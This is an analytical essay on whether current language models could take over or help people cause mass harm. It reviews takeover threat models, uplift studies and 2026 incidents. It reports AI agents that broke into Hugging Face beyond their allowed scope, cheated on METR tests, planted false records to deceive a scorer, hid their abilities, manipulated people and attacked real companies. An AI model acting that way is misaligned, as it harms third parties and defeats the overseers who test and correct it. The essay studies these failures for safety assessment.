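In-context learning is weaker evidence of a lack of reasoning than it seems. To solve the addition puzzle, a model has to work out a rule from two examples, which is similar to abstract reasoning, though very easy. So we can know that a model solved a problem by in-context learning without knowing how difficult a rule it can find.

Bonial and colleagues reply that the person who chooses the examples has already done the hard part. They also cite experiments in which models did worse on unfamiliar versions of familiar tasks, such as arithmetic in base 9, where 8 + 1 is written 10. This is good evidence that the models' skills transferred poorly. But the models still did better than chance, and Bonial and colleagues themselves reject the view that models merely repeat likely words. They describe an experiment in which researchers invented the phrase "winking at pringles",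 defined it once as indulging in frivolity, and found that models could interpret it in new sentences.

The step from following instructions to being under control has bigger problems. An instruction rarely covers everything a model might do to carry it out. Someone who tells an agent to get more customers for a web shop has not said whether it may post fake reviews. Training by reward can make this worse, because it strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Berti and colleagues report that models have developed deception and reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend. Even a perfectly obedient model can be dangerous if the person giving the instructions wants to do harm. In its announcement, Bath accepts that people can misuse models, but its examples are fake news and fraud.

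If models rely on patterns from their training data, as the theory holds, they should behave erratically where those patterns are weak or ambiguous. Bonial and colleagues predict this, and say that small changes to a story about a social blunder can change a model's judgement of it. Tayyar Madabushi warns users that models will probably make errors on complex tasks without clear instructions. These errors are signs of limited ability, but a model that fails unexpectedly is still unsafe to put in charge of a power grid.

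Another problem is that the study looked only at abilities that appear without explicit training. That makes sense for testing whether reasoning emerges by itself, but not for assessing danger. A model trained to find security flaws may become very good at hacking, even though that ability would not be emergent. Bonial and colleagues also limit their claims to models that only process text. They exclude agents and models with tools, since feedback and additional computation can greatly change what a model can do. Many scenarios in which AI gains power involve these systems.

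Finally, the experiments could not show what later models would be unable to do, since a larger model can succeed where a smaller one failed. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, did no better than chance on the Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers thought the model's design or its training task might be responsible. But Wei and colleagues report that PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights and no major change of design, succeeded. Berti and colleagues doubt that the Bath and Darmstadt findings still apply after the progress of models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1. Models have since reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which makes the prediction in Bath's announcement that models were highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills look wrong. These scores do not prove that pretraining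 alone can produce such reasoning, since developers also trained these models by reward.

The study gave reason to doubt that dangerous reasoning had already appeared unnoticed in the models it tested. It could support claim A for those models, but it could not show that language models are inherently safe.

### Baum's verdict

Baum relied on published evidence rather than a theory of how models work. For each characteristic on his list, he assessed how far current models were from what a takeover might need. The models showed some ability in all six capabilities, but the gaps were large.

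The biggest gap was in strategizing, arguably the most important capability. Researchers had asked GPT-4 to write sentences that would still make sense with their words in reverse order, as "Alice likes Bob" does. It wrote "We need both to survive", which becomes "Survive to both need we". The researchers attributed the failure to poor planning. The test is rather narrow, because GPT-4 had to write from left to right and could not revise, but Baum cites similar failures on other planning tasks. Some models did write about avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources, which would be worrying goals in a system that could strategize, but Baum points out that they may only have been imitating their training data.

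For intelligence amplification, he found experiments in which models helped improve themselves. In one, models wrote a million programming problems with solutions, and training on these made the models better at programming. But they improved only in that field, and people and companies still made nearly all the progress at the frontier.

Models could also help people with hacking and with research, especially in chemistry. Baum considered this very different from a model that breaks into computers for its own purposes or leads the development of a new weapon. Meta, for example, withdrew its scientific model Galactica after only three days online because it produced false science.

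The models did best at social manipulation and economic productivity. One model reportedly persuaded a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, by claiming to be a person with a vision impairment. In a game where one player secretly kills the others, more advanced models were better at playing the killer. Models also made workers, especially less skilled ones, more productive. But they regularly invented facts, and their developers were losing money, so Baum doubted that they could automate a whole economy.

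Baum was less sure about dangerous goals. He imagined an extreme case in which a model takes over the world to get more computing power for choosing the next piece of text. A model that knows only patterns in text might not know that there is a world to take over. It would then have no dangerous goal, but it would probably also be incapable of a takeover. A model that understood the world well enough to take it over might well have dangerous goals. The two probabilities in his formula could therefore rise together as models improve.

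He concluded that the probability of current models being capable of takeover was low, "perhaps very low". He gave three reasons not to set it at zero:

- The models might have abilities that nobody had discovered, although many people had studied them closely.
- Researchers do not know for certain which capabilities a takeover needs.
- The models might be hiding their abilities to make people think they were safe.

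This conclusion is more modest than Bath's and better supported. It also doesn't rule out danger from systems in which a language model is only one component. Researchers had already combined a model with planning software to play Diplomacy, a board game about alliances and betrayal. Baum thought language models might contribute to takeover risk mainly as parts of such systems, with other software making up for their weaknesses.

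### What would have changed Baum's mind

Baum recommended watching for growth in the capabilities on his list, and for attempts by AI systems to acquire power. His account of the gaps suggests more specific signs:

- Models do most of the research that improves the leading models.
- They can plan towards distant goals in complex situations, including against intelligent opponents.
- They hack autonomously in pursuit of their own goals, for instance to escape restrictions or seize computing power.
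- They develop powerful technologies without people leading the work.

If such signs appeared, governments or companies might need to halt development until they had dealt with the danger. They would have to act early, since they might be unable to do anything after a takeover. Baum thought severe measures might not be justified without such signs.

He did not say how much change would be enough, so people can disagree about whether a sign has appeared. Claude writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, but writing code is only part of research. The agents that hacked into Hugging Face's systems had no permission, but they did it during an evaluation, and it is debatable whether they had goals of their own. If a model hid its abilities, as Baum's third reason allows, monitoring might also not reveal the warning signs until it was too late to act on them.

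## Can present models help people cause mass harm?

Baum's list describes AI systems that take power for themselves. Someone who wants to cause harm already has a goal and can make plans, so even a model that could never take over anything might give them dangerous help. How much danger this adds depends on uplift, which is how much more the model helps them than other available help would.

### How researchers measure uplift

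If 10% of people succeed at a task with the internet alone, and 15% succeed when they also have a model, the model's uplift is five percentage points, or a ratio of 1.5. To measure this, researchers have to watch people attempt the task, which is slow and expensive, and they can't run the experiment with a real weapon. So they mostly rely on easier tests that measure something other than uplift.

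A knowledge test is a set of questions, often multiple-choice, about a hazardous subject. It is inexpensive to run, and researchers can repeat it with every new model, but it measures only knowledge. A model could answer every question correctly and still provide no uplift if the same facts are in any textbook.

In an expert red-team exercise, specialists act as attackers. They ask for harmful help, try to get round the model's refusals and judge whether its answers would work. This shows what a skilled and persistent user can get out of the model, though a specialist might have managed without it. A novice may get much less, because they can't easily spot a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question.

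In a randomized trial, researchers measure uplift directly by assigning people at random to work with or without a model and comparing how many in each group succeed. The result applies only to similar people, tasks and models, and developers have usually released better models by the time the researchers publish it.

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemistry and biology. It scored each model's knowledge, its resistance to persistent attempts to get harmful help, and how usable its harmful answers were when that resistance failed. The correlations between these scores were only about 0.33 to 0.56. Models with similar knowledge differed a lot in resistance, and the most resistant models did not give less usable answers when their resistance failed. An AI model did the scoring and rated the answers about 18 points more harmful, on a 100-point scale, than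 human experts did, so such scores are better for ranking models than for judging how dangerous any of them is.

### Biology and chemistry

The best evidence on uplift in biology is a randomized trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Each worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was of a type not known to cause disease. Half of the participants had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

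The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 people without them (6.6%).

A difference of one person means very little. The researchers had planned the trial on the assumption that about 40% of participants would succeed with models and 19% without. So few finished that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if models had doubled the odds of success.

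The results for individual tasks are more informative. Among people with models, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells and keeping them alive, compared with 55.3% of those without. This difference narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and people with models were more likely to complete 21 of them.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices succeed at a task without a model, the best estimate is that 28% would succeed with one, with an interval from 15% to 52%. Models might therefore hinder novices slightly or more than double their chances. The researchers put the probability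 that models help at all at about 86%. A tenfold improvement is very unlikely given this interval, at least for these models and this kind of user.

The researchers estimated a ratio of only 1.32 for completing all three core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying the single-task estimate of 1.42 across three tasks would give nearly 2.9, which would exaggerate the uplift.

A small ratio can still matter if the outcome is terrible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people a year attempt an attack and each has a one in 1,000 chance of success. On average, one attack would succeed every ten years. A ratio of 1.42 would shorten that interval to about seven years, and a ratio of 2.62 to less than four.

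Models that beat experts on biology tests gave novices little help, partly because laboratory work depends on skills that are difficult to put into words. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single language model, presumably because they could watch someone do the work. The models also often gave wrong answers about which genetic material to use, and novices would have found these errors hard to spot. Participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

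Participants in the trial did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or join the separate tasks into one project, which are some of the hardest parts of a real project. The trial also did not include experts, who can tell good advice from bad and might gain more. Most importantly, the participants used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

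#### What tests of newer models have found

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, more than a year after the trial. OpenAI rates the model's abilities in biology and chemistry as High, a level that requires extra safeguards, but not as Critical, the next level up. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report, the model did slightly worse than its predecessor on the tests for High and slightly better on those for Critical.

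Biosecurity researchers outside OpenAI reached a similar conclusion. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models rather than a distinct jump in ability. The researchers were more concerned about an early version of the model that OpenAI had supplied with its external filters off. It rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout.

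A model can be rated High even if no one has measured large uplift. Flat test scores also don't prove that a model is weak, because it may have scored below its ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor, could do this undetected when researchers pushed it to.

OpenAI has also begun to test whether a model can contribute to research, which is a separate concern from whether it can teach a beginner. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several of these tests. In one, the model has to predict which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 results that academics have not yet published, so the answers cannot be in its training data. In others, it has to invent methods for computational biology or carry out simulated laboratory work. A good score would suggest that a model could help trained scientists, whom the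 randomized trial did not study. But simulated work does not require keeping real cells alive, which many of the novices in that trial struggled to do.

### Hacking

A biological attack requires someone to do laboratory work, but an AI agent can run every command in a hacking attack itself. If a model can complete an attack alone, a person with no technical skill could use it to carry out that attack, provided they had access to it without its safeguards. Tests of autonomous hacking therefore give a rough minimum for what a novice could do with unrestricted access, although they do not compare people with and without a model.

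The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that an agent tries to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. If every step had to work the first time, an agent would need to get each one right about 96% of the time to finish three attempts in ten, and about 98% of the time to finish six in ten. Agents can often retry a failed step, so the success rate they need per step may be lower.

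According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in April 2026. The news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* also gives results for a later version of Mythos and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That later version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy.

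| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

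Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive research. AISI's staff spent five months building and securing it, had experts review its defences and planted no route for an attacker to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that they expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours, but a typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra needed nearly 43 hours and $429.

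The models also succeeded in a new way. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the agents received only the objective. They formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Recall of published break-ins is unlikely to explain this. The result provides little evidence about claim B, though, because OpenAI also trains these models by reward.

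Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one Windows security feature. Automated protection was running, but no human team was watching for intruders. AISI had also intended the models to break into external machines first, but a configuration error let them reach the protected internal systems directly. The models still had no login details, but in effect they started inside the network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI will test both starting positions in the next version.

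The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable description of the models' ability, which better tools, a larger budget or a human partner could improve. But the perfect score is not a minimum for attacks on real companies, where defenders may notice and respond. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advised on the range, says the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. It thinks the newest models could perhaps compromise some British company networks by themselves, however. One reason, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift*, is that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

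#### High and Critical

OpenAI classifies hacking ability by the same two levels, High and Critical. It first treated a model as High in February 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for Critical, either of which is enough:

- The model can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working ways to exploit them, without human help.
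- Given only a general goal, the model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

In September 2026, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model. The model got a perfect score on a test of exploiting known flaws, but some of them may have been in its training data. OpenAI then wrote a second test with 20 recent flaws, and the model found two previously unknown flaws while solving it. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary account. GPT-6.2 Astra, also designated Critical, ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts in a similar test with recent browser flaws, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

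Some targets can still withstand a model rated "Critical". The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra separately and concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that criminals could use it to do meaningful damage to real systems. But the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets, and GPT-6.2 Astra later failed the 15 hardest challenges as well. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra was barely better at avoiding detection than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, scoring 52% compared with 51%. This matters when interpreting Zero Energy, because nobody there was trying to catch the intruder.

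#### From ability to actual attacks

The public versions of these models do not offer all of this ability. OpenAI limits access to the most advanced hacking functions, and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a test of attempts to get around its rules. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of getting through at least once. In practice the attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts, so the real figure could be very different. A complete attack would also require much more than one successful request.

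Such safeguards will matter less once people can download similar models, run them on their own computers and remove the restrictions. The NCSC's deputy technology chief says downloadable models are four to six months behind the leading ones and expects them to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027.

Actual attacks have so far been less sophisticated than the tests. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses and did only what ordinary criminals could already do, but they worked faster, more persistently and more cheaply. In November, an attack disrupted the online services of the British department that pays pensions and benefits, though regular payments continued. The prime minister said AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, but the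 investigation is not complete.

### Persuasion

Fraudsters and governments that spread propaganda can already hire persuasive people, so a fair test of uplift compares models with skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison in four experiments with nearly 7,000 participants and 19,000 conversations.

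In the first three experiments, each participant rated a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a model or a person, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted about something unrelated. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

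| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | The models' lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters then practised against the model that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the increase was small enough to be due to chance, and the model still led by about four points.

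The models won largely because they wrote more. They produced about 294 words per reply in less than a second, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted model made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation, compared with 12 for the restricted one. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. So a model can beat experts at persuasion without understanding people deeply or reasoning especially well. This supports the suspicion that social manipulation depends less on abstract reasoning than strategizing does.

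The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more, and those who talked to a model gave about 21 pence more.

Most of this influence wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the political conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

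How much the fading matters depends on the crime. A fraudster only needs the victim to believe a story until the money is gone, but a movement trying to seize power would need to keep its supporters. The participants had also agreed to paid conversations with strangers, whereas an attacker would first have to get people's attention. Nobody in the experiments had to do anything harmful or risky, and persuading someone to give a few pence to a children's charity is very different from persuading an engineer to sabotage a power station.

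### Serious harm, mass casualties and extinction

Serious harm, such as stolen savings or disabled hospital computers, can ruin lives but leaves society able to recover. Mass-casualty harm means thousands of deaths or more. Extinction means that everyone dies, so no recovery is possible.

There is strong evidence that current models can help people cause serious harm. Models can break into realistic networks, and criminals already use AI in real attacks. The persuasion experiments also support this conclusion, because large-scale fraud and propaganda depend on conversations that a model can now conduct more cheaply and effectively than a trained person.

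There is less evidence that present models can help cause mass casualties. A cyberattack can kill many people if it disables something they depend on, such as hospitals or the water supply. Cooling Tower is the most relevant of AISI's ranges because it simulates industrial equipment, but a successful run does not show how many people a real attack would kill or how quickly engineers could restore the equipment. The biology trial concerns skills an attacker might need, but these are only part of making a weapon, and the trial's wide interval is consistent with both no uplift and a worrying amount. OpenAI's High rating is a reason for caution about newer models, but it does not reduce that uncertainty.

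None of these experiments tested anything close to extinction. RAND's researchers pointed out that even a pathogen that killed nearly everyone it reached would probably leave isolated communities alive. Uplift also multiplies a person's existing chance of success, so if nobody can cause extinction without a model, making existing methods 2.62 times as likely to succeed would barely change the risk of extinction.

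A model could also change this by contributing a discovery that makes a previously impossible attack possible. A trial in which novices follow known procedures cannot detect this danger. The more relevant tests for extinction risk are therefore the new ones that measure whether a model can predict the results of unpublished experiments or invent methods, though a model that scored well on them would still be far from producing a weapon that could reach everyone.

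## Can present models act on their own against their developers' instructions?

To take over, AI systems would have to work for long periods without guidance and against the wishes of the people responsible for them, whereas in misuse a person supplies the purpose. Researchers can test in advance whether models are able to do this. It is harder to test whether they would, and the best evidence comes from incidents in 2026 in which agents did things nobody wanted them to do.

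### How long a task can a model complete?

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, measures their ability as a time horizon. METR has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to do most of them and records how long they take. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR plots the agent's success against the human time on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling of time has the same width, and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%.

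One way to write such a curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take an invented agent with h = 2 hours and b = 1. On a two-hour task, t/h is 1 and the chance of success is 1/2. On a half-hour task it is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%, and on an eight-hour task it is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. This agent's 80% time horizon is therefore only half an hour.

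OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Its chance of success varied between tasks of about that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Time horizons are based on how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can keep working. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do, and they can also run for days without finishing anything.

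In January, METR (2026) reported that its original measurements showed the time horizon of the leading models doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. But when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Its test set has few tasks that long. In January the set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured how long people take for only five of them and used estimates for the rest.

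METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to find out about hidden tests. The cheating made the method unreliable in another way, because METR got three very different results depending on how it treated these attempts.

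| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | – |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that, by the usual rule, GPT-5.6 was roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. By the most generous rule, it could do nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of such work.

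METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The 11.3-hour figure counts cheating as failure and may be too low, because the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Leaving the attempts out removes all data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR instead relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

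Even a reliable figure of 11 hours would not mean that a model could do 11 hours of any professional's work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR compares the agents with people who are new to the project. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and they also do worse when someone judges the whole result instead of running an automatic check. A takeover would be extremely messy, because opponents would change their behaviour and there would be no list of criteria for success.

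The 50% success rate would ruin most plans that need several such tasks in a row. But when a failed attempt has no consequences, as is often the case in hacking, large numbers of unreliable agents can be very effective. If ten agents independently try the same task, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.9%. Large numbers of agents would be less help with a bluff that can be tried only once.

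### Can models do the research that improves models?

Baum's first warning sign was that models do most of the research that improves the leading models. Claude writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, and Business Standard reports that its engineers produced about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Researchers who produce eight times as much code don't necessarily make eight times as much progress, because writing code is only part of their work. If coding takes half the time in a hypothetical project and models make it eight times as fast, the project takes 1/2 + 1/16 of its original time, or about 56%, so it runs only about 1.8 times as fast. Researchers still have to choose the experiments, wait for the results and interpret them. To speed up the whole project eightfold, models would have to take over those parts as well.

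METR concluded in June that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which these conclusions do not cover.

An investigation in August shows more concretely what models contribute to research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, most of them extremely long. They couldn't read these themselves, so GPT-5.6 Sol agents did most of the analysis, using about $400,000 worth of access to the model.

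The agents wrote well over a thousand pages. One left a large amount of data out of a draft graph, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of records. The researchers did not notice some of these errors for quite a while. The agents also often failed to highlight the most important findings and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One analysis did not make clear that an agent had behaved deceptively.

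Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But they also say nobody could have done the investigation by hand in the time they had. The investigation fits METR's verdict, though it was not a controlled test. The agents let three people cover far more material than they could have alone, but those people still had to work out what was important and what was wrong.

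### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking tasks. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. The other was an internal research model, not intended for release, that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. About 95% of the agents involved in the break-in ran on the internal model. OpenAI had switched off or reduced the usual safeguards because it wanted to see the models' full ability.

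Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data proving it had got in. The instructions ruled out any other route. The agents were also supposed to work separately, without internet access. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

Agents had already started to communicate during training in May. One of them needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note on a server that many agents shared, asking others to upload the file if they found it. Other agents found such notes and wrote their own. In late June, agents gained administrator rights on the server, and on 4 July their activity crashed it. OpenAI replaced the server, fixed the weakness it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for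 incidents did not realise at the time that the agents' communication was important.

On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task asked for help on the new server. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents were surprisingly well organised. The first agent passed its notes to another with a much larger budget, and this second agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Agents set up mailboxes and a system of vetoes. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, they began to sign important messages cryptographically.

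Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flags without breaking into anything, and they could have submitted these for full marks. But they had read a research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would examine the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. Most of what they did over the next few days was an attempt to get past this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not have.

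The agents targeted Hugging Face because it might hold information about the scorer or records of earlier attempts at the tasks. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet. On 11 July agents got into the company's systems, and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had already been active on the message board for several hours, more than 90% took part. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took further login details and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They got from a single machine to administrator-level access in several parts of the company's network in less than 13 hours.

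At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including all the main organisers of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that something outside the agents' control ended their runs, but do not know what. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

OpenAI found out only because of a separate intrusion on 19 July, when agents running on a different unreleased model gained administrator rights in parts of OpenAI's research systems, partly by using keys that earlier agents had left behind. An alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate, and the next day they found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files. OpenAI then stopped the tests, and by 25 July it had ended all training and use of the internal model mainly responsible.

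### Why did the agents do it?

The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, so investigators could read it afterwards. Statements here about what an agent wanted or believed describe what it wrote.

Wijk and colleagues examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. The researchers judged that the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them, and solutions or records for about 30. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. On both accounts the agents were trying to pass a test, and the difference may not mean much, because a GPT-5.6 Sol agent did the classification, the researchers had no time to check it closely, and the two motives are hard to separate.

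They also acknowledged that they were breaking the rules. One wrote that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then added "However task impossible, peers doing it" and joined in. A few agents held back. One identified the attack as malicious and decided to avoid it. Another asked on the message board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset from an account it had found on a hacked computer, and a third agent vetoed this because it would mean manipulating a real person. The agent that objected was apparently the one that had found the login details for Hugging Face.

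In the roughly 1,300 records, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none tried to. One decided that reporting exposed login details was not part of its task.

Some agents also volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, so that the others might learn something about the scorer. Agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers with little budget left and sometimes pressured them. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and thinks they carried this habit over to situations without the tool.

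About 7% of the records contained false entries that agents had planted to test ways of deceiving the scorer. The investigators found very little reasoning about deceiving people, which is somewhat reassuring. But they used GPT-5.6 Sol to search the records, and agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but admit that they might not have noticed if it had.

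OpenAI traces much of this behaviour to training by reward. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the practice website had no way of setting the time. The agent looked around, found that it could take full control of the computer, and used this to change the time. It was rewarded, which made such behaviour more likely in future. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings in this way more often as training went on. Impossible tasks then gave them a reason to probe. Tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of ExploitGym, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

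After the incident, OpenAI ran a new test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the standard instructions and software of OpenAI's products. These experiments were early, but they suggest that the same model can behave very differently in another setting. The result is more reassuring about the public versions than about tests with tens of thousands of agents. A hundredfold drop from 700 agents would still leave seven, and one agent was enough to start the message board.

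### Other incidents in 2026

Hugging Face was the largest incident but not the only one. Hindustan Times describes four that Anthropic disclosed between July and September. All of them happened during hacking tests in which somebody had connected the models to the internet by mistake:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into an outside system and read a user's personal information, after its attempts to abort had failed.
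- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before it backed off.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious piece of software, which real systems then installed.

These cases are weaker evidence of disobedience than the one at OpenAI, because Anthropic had told the models to hack something, and at least one of them seems to have mistaken a real company for an imaginary one. The harm was still real, and a model that can't tell an exercise from an actual attack is dangerous even when it isn't disobeying.

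In August, AISI reported that leading models had tried to manipulate people to achieve their goals. It recorded 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In December 2025, researchers working with ROME, an agent built on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had already noticed unauthorised behaviour, including attempts to mine cryptocurrency. This is a small example of what Baum meant by a system being economically productive for its own ends, although attempts to mine coins do not amount to a source of income.

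OpenAI had trouble with long-running models before it learned of its connection to the Hugging Face break-in. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI model that failed in ways the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring and then allowed limited use again. It published this account on 20 July, the day it discovered its connection to the break-in.

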